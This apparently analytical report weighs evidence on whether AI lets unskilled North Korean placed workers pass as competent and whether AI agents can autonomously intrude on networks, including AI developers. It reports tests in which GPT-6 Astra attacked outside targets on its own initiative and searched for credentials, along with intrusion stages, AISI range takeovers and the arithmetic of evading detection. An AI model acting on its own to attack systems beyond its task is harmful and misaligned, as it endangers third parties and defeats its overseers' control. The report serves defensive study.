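Both descriptions could be right about different people. OpenAI's June case study distinguishes core operators, who advertised for accomplices and tried to automate CVs, from probable contractors, who completed applications and asked about their pay. Some of the people posing as applicants seemed to be in Africa. A contractor who fills in forms under a false name may know little about programming. But OpenAI sorted these people by what they did, not by skill, so the case study doesn't show that anyone doing the engineering lacked skill.

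Usage records will exaggerate the unskilled share of a mixed workforce. Suppose a team has eight good programmers who each ask a chatbot five questions a day, and two novices who each ask 100. The novices are a fifth of the team but ask 200 of its 240 daily questions, or 83 per cent. A random sample of the questions will therefore come mostly from novices, although an official who interviews the workers will find that most are good programmers.

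Workers who share one job may also share an AI account, which could mislead an analyst in another way. An account in a skilled worker's name could contain questions from a less able person who had taken over his shift or job.

AI may also have changed whom the teams recruit. Managers who once needed university-trained programmers may now accept people who can follow a chatbot's instructions, much as Anthropic suggests. Governments that have tracked the scheme for years would then have seen skilled workers, while an AI company looking at recent accounts would see less skilled ones. If so, workers who started after about 2023 should be less able on average than earlier ones, but neither Anthropic nor Okta compares workers by when they started.

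The alert came almost a year after Anthropic's report and still describes high-level skills. Unless the governments were repeating an old description, new recruits have joined the trained workers without replacing them. Okta also saw candidates signing in to free courses that it says give only a cursory knowledge of particular programming languages. That would help a programmer pick up an unfamiliar language more than it would help a beginner.

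This evidence best fits a mixed workforce. Some workers are probably well trained and use AI to save time or improve their English, while others seem to depend on it heavily. None of the companies estimates the proportion of each, which matters to employers because a harder technical interview might exclude the workers who depend on AI but would do little to stop the well-trained ones.

### The comparison nobody has made

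When Anthropic banned the workers' accounts, it may have created a rough test of what they could do without AI. If they could not function without Claude, their work should have suffered immediately, unless they switched to another model. Anthropic does not report what happened to them after the bans, and it probably had no way to find out.

Switching to another AI system would not be hard. In October 2024, Anthropic banned two of four accounts that a group of fake recruiters had just opened, before the group had asked Claude anything. The group abandoned the other two accounts but still went on to develop new malware and compromise more than 140 victims, so it either found another AI system or did not need one.

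Each AI developer sees only what happens on its own models. If a worker wrote code with Claude and rehearsed interviews with ChatGPT, Anthropic would see only the coding and OpenAI only the rehearsals. The 61 per cent for frontend development is therefore a share of the workers' use of Claude, which may differ from their overall use of AI. OpenAI says it could see only a small portion of the activity it was investigating. If a worker runs a freely available model on his own computer, no AI company has a record of it.

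Both companies' cases also date from 2025. AI coding systems have improved since then, so workers may now rely on them more or do the same work with fewer questions.

### The employer's view

Employers could say whether the work was any good, but little of what they know has become public. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes to target marketing, sales, and medical* quotes Huntress, a security company that has investigated several of these hires, as finding that workers are "oftentimes actually doing the legitimate work they were hired to do". ITPro reports that Huntress's research found at least five successful hires so far this year. That is too few for a general estimate, and Huntress's statement doesn't cover how well the workers did the work or how much of it came from a chatbot.

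The Huntress cases suggest that the scheme has moved beyond programming. Three of the workers were at an Australian healthcare company, and another had a sales and marketing job under a stolen identity. Conant and Tilley also saw applications for payroll and accounting jobs. In a sales job, AI's help with language may matter more than its help with code, so a worker could benefit a great deal from AI without the case being evidence for Anthropic's claim about technical skill.

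A survey of employers could fill part of this gap if companies that had discovered a placed worker reported how long he had stayed, how his managers had rated him and what gave him away. It would still miss every company that never noticed one. A question only about whether a company had "encountered" a fake candidate would not distinguish an applicant whom a recruiter rejected in five minutes from a worker who stayed for a year.

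Readers would also need to know who ran the survey and who paid for it, because companies that sell identity checks or monitoring benefit from alarming results. The same caution applies to the counts of interviews and infiltrated companies, since Okta and CrowdStrike both sell protection against this kind of threat. Okta says its research directly influenced the identity-checking features it offers customers. Its figures may still be right, but its commercial interest is a reason to want someone else to repeat the work.

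Performance reviews and comments on code from before the discovery would be better evidence than managers' answers afterwards. A manager who has just learned that an employee was a fraud may well remember his work as worse than it was.

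## Experiments on how far AI raises an unskilled person's performance

A manager can rate only the work a placed worker did with AI, not what he would have done without it. A randomised controlled trial can estimate the difference, called uplift, by assigning AI to some people or tasks at random and comparing their results with the rest. The assignment is random because people who choose to use AI may already be more able or more enthusiastic than those who don't. Most trials test single tasks that take minutes or hours, so their results apply only loosely to a job that lasts months.

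### Ordinary office and programming work

Early trials of coding assistants mostly measured speed. According to *AI-driven Software Development* (2026), Peng and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot substantially reduced the time programmers took to complete set tasks. Cui and colleagues also found gains in field studies, but these depended heavily on the setting. Both groups used tools far weaker than today's.

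Some researchers have found that AI helps weak performers more than strong ones, an effect known as skill-levelling. This would only partly support the claim that an unskilled person can pass as competent. If a beginner's score triples from 10 to 30, an employer who expects 70 will still notice.

*AI and the future of work*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a pilot trial with 500 people and four office tasks that needed no specialist knowledge. People with AI scored 22 per cent higher than people without it on monitoring a process and 23 per cent higher on specifying equipment. They did no better at explaining information to others, but took 42 per cent less time. AI made no significant difference to the fourth task, planning and writing a forward-looking proposal.

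The Institute calls these results preliminary and does not break them down by skill. It also used AI to mark the answers, and human markers agreed with the AI least on the planning task, so inconsistent marking may have hidden a small effect. Still, the planning result matters for long-term employment, because a senior programmer has to decide what needs doing, while a junior one may get precise instructions.

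METR, an American research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested people at the other end of the skill range. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers working on mature software projects that they had known for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

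METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the first trial.

| Trial and participants | Change in time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

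The new estimates point to a gain in speed, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the developers who expected most from AI were often unwilling to work without it. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

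Neither trial included novices, so neither tests the first claim, and METR (2025) worried that readers would take the original slowdown to mean that AI tools were not useful in general. It is more relevant here that the developers thought AI had made them much faster when it had slowed them down, so a placed worker's own account of how much AI helps him would be poor evidence. The recruitment problem would also affect any trial of people who depend on AI, since those who depend on it most have the strongest reason to avoid the group without it.

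Someone who completes a task with AI may still be unable to repeat it alone. CyLab Security Academy (2026), which runs computer-security competitions for students, compared its results from 2021 to 2026. Students who came back to compete after AI tools became widespread improved at nearly half the earlier rate, even after an adjustment for their time on the platform. New entrants arrived better prepared than before. AI may not be the cause of the slower improvement, because the study compared different years rather than running a trial, and students who start at a higher level have less room to improve. If AI slowed students' improvement by doing work they used to learn from, the same effect might not matter to a placed worker who always has AI at hand. He would need the knowledge mainly when a colleague asked why he built something the way he did.

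### Novices and hacking tasks

Very few published trials have given novices AI for offensive security tasks, which involve attacking a system. The AI Security Institute commissioned the most substantial one from RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people of differing skill three series of challenges, each imitating an attack from start to finish. Half the participants could use leading 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI.

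On the easiest series, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for participants with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder series, with or without AI. Partly because the trial was small, most of the estimates were statistically insignificant, meaning that chance could explain them. If half of the participants were novices, each group of novices had about 40 people, and a difference of 18 points would have a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. The trial therefore neither establishes that AI helped novices with a whole attack nor rules out a useful amount of help.

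Novices gained most on the opening questions of each series. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some mix of basic skills and the motivation to carry on, rather than making them better at every later step. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, but this result was not statistically significant and compares only those who succeeded. The models' safeguards also hindered people with AI. Half of them met refusals, and 40 per cent of the people refused had to ask at least three more times. An attacker using a model without such safeguards might have gained more.

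AI models changed faster than researchers could study them. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using two newer Anthropic models. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given up to eight hours. In the first trial, a person had to understand a chatbot's advice and carry it out, whereas the agent needed only simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge.

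Despite the title, no novices took part in this second study. RAND's researchers typed the instructions and dealt with processes that had stopped responding. They also noticed one model exploiting progress that another had made on the same target, so not every solution started from scratch. Nobody was defending the systems. Even so, the small and uncertain uplift from chatbots in 2025 is now a poor guide to what a novice could do with an agent. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who run such trials, describes shared collections of tasks and versioned testing systems as emerging solutions to methodological problems. These should also make it easier to repeat a trial when the models change.

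Competitions have more participants than experiments but provide weaker comparisons. Hack The Box, which sells security training, held a contest in November 2025 and reported the results in *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*. Among teams that attempted a challenge, 73.3 per cent of the 120 with AI agents solved at least one, compared with 46 per cent of the 958 without. Averaged over the challenges, the teams with AI had 3.2 times the success rate of the others, but the ratio was 1.69 among the top 5 per cent of teams.

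Hack The Box takes the falling ratio as evidence that AI helps less skilled people most. But it sorted teams by final rank rather than prior skill, so the lower ranks may include able people who lost interest. The ratio also has less room to rise among strong teams, because a team that already solves 60 per cent of the challenges can't triple its score. Finally, the company does not describe assigning AI to teams at random, and people who can set up an agent for a hacking contest may well be better at hacking too.

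In its report, the company warns of a "productivity illusion", in which junior staff solve more problems with AI but cannot check its answers. This is plausible and would matter a great deal for a placed worker, but the company gives no results from testing the same people without AI.

Other studies deal with defence or with learning. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) reports that non-experts with little experience of network data improved significantly at detecting intrusions when they worked with a language model. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) is a case study of how AI agents affect a novice's entry into hacking contests. A case study can show where a beginner gets stuck, but it cannot measure how much AI would help beginners on average.

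Two trials in biology suggest how much the type of task matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and wrote code on a computer. Those with only the internet were right about 5 per cent of the time, while those who also had language models were right more than 17 per cent of the time, or about three and a half times as often. The paper describes the second group as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is an odds ratio.

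*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a physical laboratory. Only 5.2 per cent of those with AI completed the whole set of tasks, against 6.6 per cent of those with the internet alone, a difference well within chance. A later analysis estimated that novices with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Knowing the answer evidently did not give people the practical skill to use it. Software is easier because an agent can often type the commands as well as explain them. In a remote job, the closest equivalent to laboratory work may be dealing with colleagues, which the worker has to do in person or at least on camera.

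### Can AI do a whole remote job?

If an agent could do all of a worker's tasks, the worker's own ability would hardly matter. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how close agents are to this, using real projects that professionals had been paid to complete through Upwork, a freelancing website. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). Human experts compare the agent's result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

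When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives July 2026 results of 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5. The Decoder reports 16.1 per cent for Fable 5. Scale Labs publishes no confidence intervals for these rates, but a simple calculation based on 240 projects gives a range of about 11 to 20 per cent for Fable 5. Some of the rise came from better equipment. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their work.

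Fable 5 therefore failed on more than four projects in five. This average is a poor guide to its failure rate in any one occupation, such as programming, because many of the projects involve architecture, animation, audio or three-dimensional design. The agents also worked alone, whereas a placed worker could pass on a manager's comments and ask the agent to try again, although he might not notice mistakes himself.

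One project shows how bad work can look good. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its three-dimensional model was crude and had little to do with the picture, as anyone who opened the model would have seen. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human experts with an AI judge, the judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human experts did. The Center attributes this to the judge's difficulty in opening and inspecting the files properly. A busy manager who looks only at the picture could make the same mistake, so whether an unskilled worker's bad work is accepted depends partly on how carefully his employer reviews it.

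GDPval, a test from OpenAI, covers tasks from 44 occupations and gives much higher scores. CoinGeek reports that when GDPval launched in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat industry experts on 47 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5 on 38.8 per cent. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first on its version of the test with a rating of 1890, which can't be compared with these percentages.

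The best models scored 47 per cent on GDPval and 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index within about a month of each other. The scores differ largely because the tests require different kinds of work. GDPval tasks require documents, slides and spreadsheets, which language models produce easily. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks in both tests are so self-contained that even a high score would not mean that AI could replace someone in a profession. Scale Labs also left out projects that involved dealing directly with clients or had to be judged over a long period, where a worker's manner and memory matter most.

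METR measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Dubach cites METR's figures of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 719 minutes, or about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A model with a 12-hour horizon would fail on half of tasks that long, so an employee could not hand it each day's work and expect it back finished. METR also notes that its tasks are cleaner than real work. In its May 2026 page on the horizons of frontier models, METR says its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

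The Center for AI Safety found that time horizons did not fit the Remote Labor Index at all. Agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished others that would take a person hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 shows how uneven these abilities are. It had a time horizon of about 12 hours and was one of the two models that solved RAND's hacking challenges, but it succeeded on only 4.2 per cent of the freelance projects. One likely reason is that the hacking challenges have definite answers, so an agent can keep trying until it finds one. Programming is partly like that, because code can be tested automatically. But a programmer must also work out what a colleague wants from a vague request, and no automatic test can check whether the programmer has understood it.

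### Good work and convincing workers

All of these trials and tests measure output, the quality or speed of what someone hands in. A placed worker also needs credibility, meaning that his colleagues keep believing he is the person they hired and can do the job. AI can improve his output without doing much for his credibility, since he might submit excellent code and then be unable to answer a simple question about it. Many honest employees keep their jobs with unremarkable work because they explain problems well and answer messages promptly.

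Live conversation is harder to hand over to a chatbot than coding. The North Korean operators whom Recorded Future studied read a chatbot's answers aloud in interviews even when the answers were wrong, and Okta estimated that at most 10 per cent of first interviews led to another. A chatbot can suggest what to say, but the speaker has to judge in a second or two whether it makes sense. Colleagues may interrupt, mention something from last month, or share a screen and ask for the worker's opinion. A worker with a good memory and a plausible manner may cope with this better than someone who codes well.

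Time makes this harder, because a worker has to avoid being exposed every week. If the chance of exposure in any week is *q*, and each week is independent of the others, his chance of lasting *n* weeks is:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 5 per cent, he has a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten weeks, about the length of the intrusion at the Californian defence contractor, and a 26 per cent chance of lasting six months. If AI reduced *q* to 2 per cent, those chances would rise to 82 and 59 per cent, and the average job would last 50 weeks instead of 20. These risks are invented, and the real risk probably falls once colleagues trust a worker. But they show why a small improvement in handling an ordinary week's work could matter more than a large improvement in a two-hour test.

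Some employers may also care less about who does the work. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper in which Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers' profiles, education, job histories and client ratings together became 7.8 per cent less useful for predicting who got hired in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, while the hourly rate became more useful. Clients may have decided that AI made skill less important, which would help an unskilled applicant. Or they may have stopped trusting profiles that anyone could now polish with a chatbot, which might lead them to test him more thoroughly. Because the study is observational, other changes in the market could have contributed.

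Interviewers may not be good at noticing deception. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) compares software with 30 interviewers who watched recorded interviews with 30 real applicants. Three interviewers judged each applicant, and the software, which used facial expressions and head movements, was much more accurate than they were. The applicants answered five set questions, mainly about their communication skills, so nobody could ask a follow-up or an unexpected question. The study also covered only the ordinary exaggeration of job applicants. Someone reading out an AI's answers or wearing a synthetic face might give themselves away in other ways, such as pausing before every reply. The result is therefore a reason to doubt interviewers' instincts, but only weak evidence of how often they would catch an impostor.

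Even a good detection rate in an experiment can produce mostly false alarms in practice, because most real applicants are honest. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants are impostors, and an interviewer catches 8 of them but also wrongly suspects 10 per cent of the honest applicants. The interviewer will suspect 107 people, of whom 99 are innocent. An employer can't reject them all, but it can check their documents or ask them to solve a problem while talking it through.

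A better trial of credibility would have three groups work for several months: unskilled people with AI, unskilled people without it, and competent developers with it. Their colleagues would know about the study but not who was in which group. The researchers would record how long each person worked before a colleague doubted their ability, and how good their work was. The trial would be expensive and would not reproduce the stress of living under a false name, but it would test the first claim much more directly than more coding exercises would.

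### Which jobs at an AI developer would be hardest to fake?

The results should carry over best to ordinary web development, which resembles the frontend work that made up 61 per cent of the activity in Anthropic's August 2025 case. A designer often specifies what a page should look like, and the task may need little knowledge of the rest of the company. An agent can do much of the work, and a worker who can't program can still compare the result with the design.

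Research on new models is much harder to fake. A researcher has to choose which experiments justify expensive computing time and explain surprising results to experts. In the AI Security Institute's pilot, AI gave people no significant help with open-ended planning, though the pilot used a model from early 2025 and a general office task. When a training run fails at night, the infrastructure engineers who keep the large computer clusters running may have to work out the cause on a call with colleagues, and a confident wrong answer could waste days of computing. An agent that can read the system's records might be very useful then, but a worker who cannot judge its advice would take a serious risk each time they followed it.

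Many engineers at AI developers presumably use AI all day, so an impostor's reliance on it would not stand out there as it might elsewhere. METR had difficulty finding developers willing to do half of their tasks without AI, which suggests that relying on it has become normal even among experts. In a team where nobody writes much code by hand, colleagues may also stop expecting anyone to explain every line.

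The jobs that are easiest to fake should also have the least access to model weights, but this depends on how the company grants permissions. If every engineer can read all the code and internal documents, an impostor hired as a web developer can read about training methods without ever having to discuss them. The employer could not then rely on the difficulty of research work to keep impostors away from its secrets, because they could reach them from an easier job.

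## Laboratory tests of autonomous intrusion

A placed worker in an easy job is already inside his employer's network, but he may not know how to get from his laptop to anything valuable. An AI agent could do this for him if it can carry out the rest of an intrusion alone. Researchers test this in simulated networks, where an agent can attack without harming anyone. In April 2026, the best agent completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network in three attempts out of ten. By December, two newer models had taken over a better-protected network in every run they finished. But no human defenders were watching either network, so a real company might be better at stopping such attacks.

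### Puzzles and ranges

The simplest test of hacking ability is a capture-the-flag challenge, a puzzle in which the solver breaks into one system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. A cyber range simulates a whole network. Researchers connect several machines, give them accounts and files like a company's, and put the agent on one machine with a goal such as taking control of the network. The agent works until it achieves the goal or reaches the researchers' limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. If the agent fails, researchers can still count how many steps it completed.

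Someone who starts a puzzle knows that the system has a weakness, but an agent in a cyber range has to choose which machines to investigate, remember what it found hours earlier and notice when it is wasting time. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the AI Security Institute (AISI) began building its own ranges because public puzzles were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring.

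An intrusion usually goes through these stages, though an intruder may skip some and repeat others:

1. The intruder learns which computers, accounts and services the target has.
2. The intruder gets a first foothold inside the network.
3. The intruder makes sure of being able to come back.
4. The intruder gains wider permissions than the foothold provided.
5. The intruder moves from the first machine to others.
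6. The intruder finds the data or systems worth having.
7. The intruder copies the data out or takes control of the systems.

A worker placed inside an AI developer completes the second and third stages by getting the job, and probably learns some of what he needs for the first during his induction. He would need an AI agent mainly for the later stages, which cyber ranges test most fully.

### The first ranges, April and May 2026

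AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete all the steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished all 32. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts.

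Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps overall, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps each. Even a failed attempt could do a lot of damage, depending on what the model reached before it stopped. The same model solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. A high score on puzzles evidently did not guarantee that a model could finish a long attack.

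AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete the range in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the attempt provides little evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment.

A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so chance could explain Mythos Preview's rise from three to six. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the model had improved. The new version had the same name as the old one, so a company that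 reassesses its risks only when a developer announces a new model could miss such a change.

AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it network access. It drew no conclusion about well-defended systems. The test ranges had no active defenders and lacked security tools that are often present in real networks, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. But AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker who paid for more tokens might have done better.

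### How quickly agents are improving

AISI also estimates models' time horizons for hacking tasks, much as METR does for software tasks, but at a success rate of 80 per cent instead of 50. It bases these estimates on its puzzles because two ranges are too few to show a trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. If the doubling time is *D* months, the horizon grows in a year by a factor of:

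2^(12/*D*)

The revision therefore raised the estimated growth from a little under threefold a year to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either estimate predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether these results were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

AISI's puzzles can't settle this because the longest takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The human times are also uncertain, since AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks, with only a few timings for the longest six, and used experts' estimates for the rest. But the trend does not depend on any one model, as leaving one out moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The low token budget, which AISI chose so it could compare models over time, makes all of them look weaker than they are.

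Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found similar growth in a separate study with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex solved about half the tasks that take an expert roughly three hours.

Both studies used professionals to measure how hard each task was, rather than comparing how a professional and an agent behave on the same company network. On such a network, the professional might make fewer mistakes and attract less attention, while the agent could examine many machines at once and work all night. An attacker choosing between them would care about these differences as well as how long each task takes.

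### OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has two main thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 1 September, in the post *Path to Astra*, it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* sets out two ways a model can meet the threshold. The model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. The second is very close to an autonomous intrusion against an AI developer.

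OpenAI's evidence included a set of recent vulnerabilities and a test of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Astra also found two previously unknown flaws. This evidence seems to fit the first way better than the second, because a model can find and exploit a flaw without being able to work its way through a network. OpenAI was also rating its own product. It might prefer a high rating out of caution or because a powerful model attracts customers, or it might prefer a low rating because a high one requires expensive precautions.

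*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security capabilities. The model had to reach a set goal against real, current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. On the easy challenges it succeeded 63 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On the medium ones the rate rose from 15 to 30 per cent. Astra never succeeded against fully hardened targets, which have the strongest protection. It evaded detection about half the time, no better than Sol. An attacker using Astra could therefore attempt many more targets than before, but would not necessarily be harder to notice.

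In September AISI ran a simulation to test whether a pre-release version of Astra would make attacks that nobody had asked for, including supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they get from someone else. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers (software that screens requests and answers for hacking) switched off, Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs.

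The result does not show that Astra oversteps more often in general. Socket describes another simulation of 54,218 tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73, although Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. An agent that attacks outsiders on its own initiative is a liability to a thief who wants to avoid detection, because one of those outsiders may raise the alarm.

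### A network with no planted route, December 2026

Researchers usually build a range with weaknesses that lead to the goal, so they know that a solution exists. AISI did not do this in Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate parts for office work, network management and research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part.

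AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* recounts. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had. These are the results that Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and Help Net Security give:

| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
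|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A technical fault ended one other GPT-6 Astra run early. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. That cost would hardly matter to anyone trying to steal an AI developer's model weights.

AISI saw the models form hypotheses about the network, design experiments to test those hypotheses, combine what they had learned from different systems, and build or repair their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Unlike the WannaCry ransomware of 2017, these models found routes that the network's designers did not know about. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the results a rapid advance since April.

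The network was still easier to attack than a well-run company's. Automated software protected the machines, but no security team, human or AI, monitored and responded to alarms. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services, although most organisations now depend on the cloud.

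AISI also made a mistake in setting up the range that gave the models more access to internal systems than it had intended, though no login, so they in effect began partly inside the network. This weakens the result as evidence about outsiders, who would have to get that far first. It matters less for a placed worker, who starts inside anyway and has a valid login. His login might reach only a few systems, but Zero Energy is closer to his situation than AISI intended. AISI plans to test the next version from both an outside and an inside starting position.

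AISI and Irregular used the word "hardened" for different things, which may explain why Astra succeeded here but failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. Irregular tested individual products, and a single well-made product may have no flaw that the model can find. AISI tested a network, where an intruder can look for a weak combination of products, accounts and settings even when each part is sound. AISI's setup error and older software may also have helped Astra, and the two tests may have allowed different amounts of computing.

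Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, responded to the results in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes his warning that they do not prove that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today" or show a model evading a capable security team. Yet he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds. The two judgements are consistent because many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy.

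### The arithmetic of long attacks

A small improvement at each step can greatly improve an agent's chance of finishing a long attack. Suppose that an attack has *n* steps, that the agent must complete all of them, and that it completes each one with probability *p*, whatever happened at the others. Its chance of finishing is then:

*p*ⁿ

The Last Ones has 32 steps. An agent that is 95 per cent reliable at each step finishes 19 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent reliability, it finishes 72 per cent of the time. The more reliable agent is nearly four times as likely to take over the network, though an observer who watched only a few steps would hardly notice the difference.

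Persistence can have the same effect as skill. An agent that succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time would almost never complete all 32 steps if it had only one try at each. With two tries per step, its success rate per step would rise to 96 per cent and its chance of finishing to 27 per cent. With three tries, its chance of finishing would be 77 per cent. This may partly explain why AISI's models kept improving as their token budgets grew, since a larger budget allows more tries.

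In practice, some steps are harder than others, and a second try often fails for the same reason as the first. Mythos Preview's April results allow a rough check of the formula. To finish 30 per cent of the time, the model would need about a 96.3 per cent chance of completing each step, and the formula then predicts an average of about 18 completed steps. The actual average was 22. With ten attempts, the difference could be chance, but it could also mean that the model completed most steps reliably and failed at a few hard ones. In that case, a defender would gain more from strengthening defences at those steps than from making every step slightly harder.

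An attacker can also repeat the whole attack. If each run has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds is:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%

This assumes that the runs are independent and that the attacker can fail nine times without consequences, but neither assumption is safe. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, so repeating the attack with that model would probably have achieved little. In a real company, a failed run may also alert someone who then shuts the attacker out. The following table shows how much the risk of detection matters if each run still has a 30 per cent chance of success, an alert ends the whole attempt, and nobody notices a successful run until it is too late.

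| Chance that a failed run alerts the defender | Chance of success within ten runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

A company that notices half of the failed runs therefore cuts the attacker's chance of success by about half, even if it gets no better at stopping successful ones. An alert could do even more harm to a group that uses placed workers, because the worker might lose his job and the group would need another identity, another set of interviews and perhaps months of waiting to secure a new placement.

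### Defenders, unfamiliar systems and safeguards

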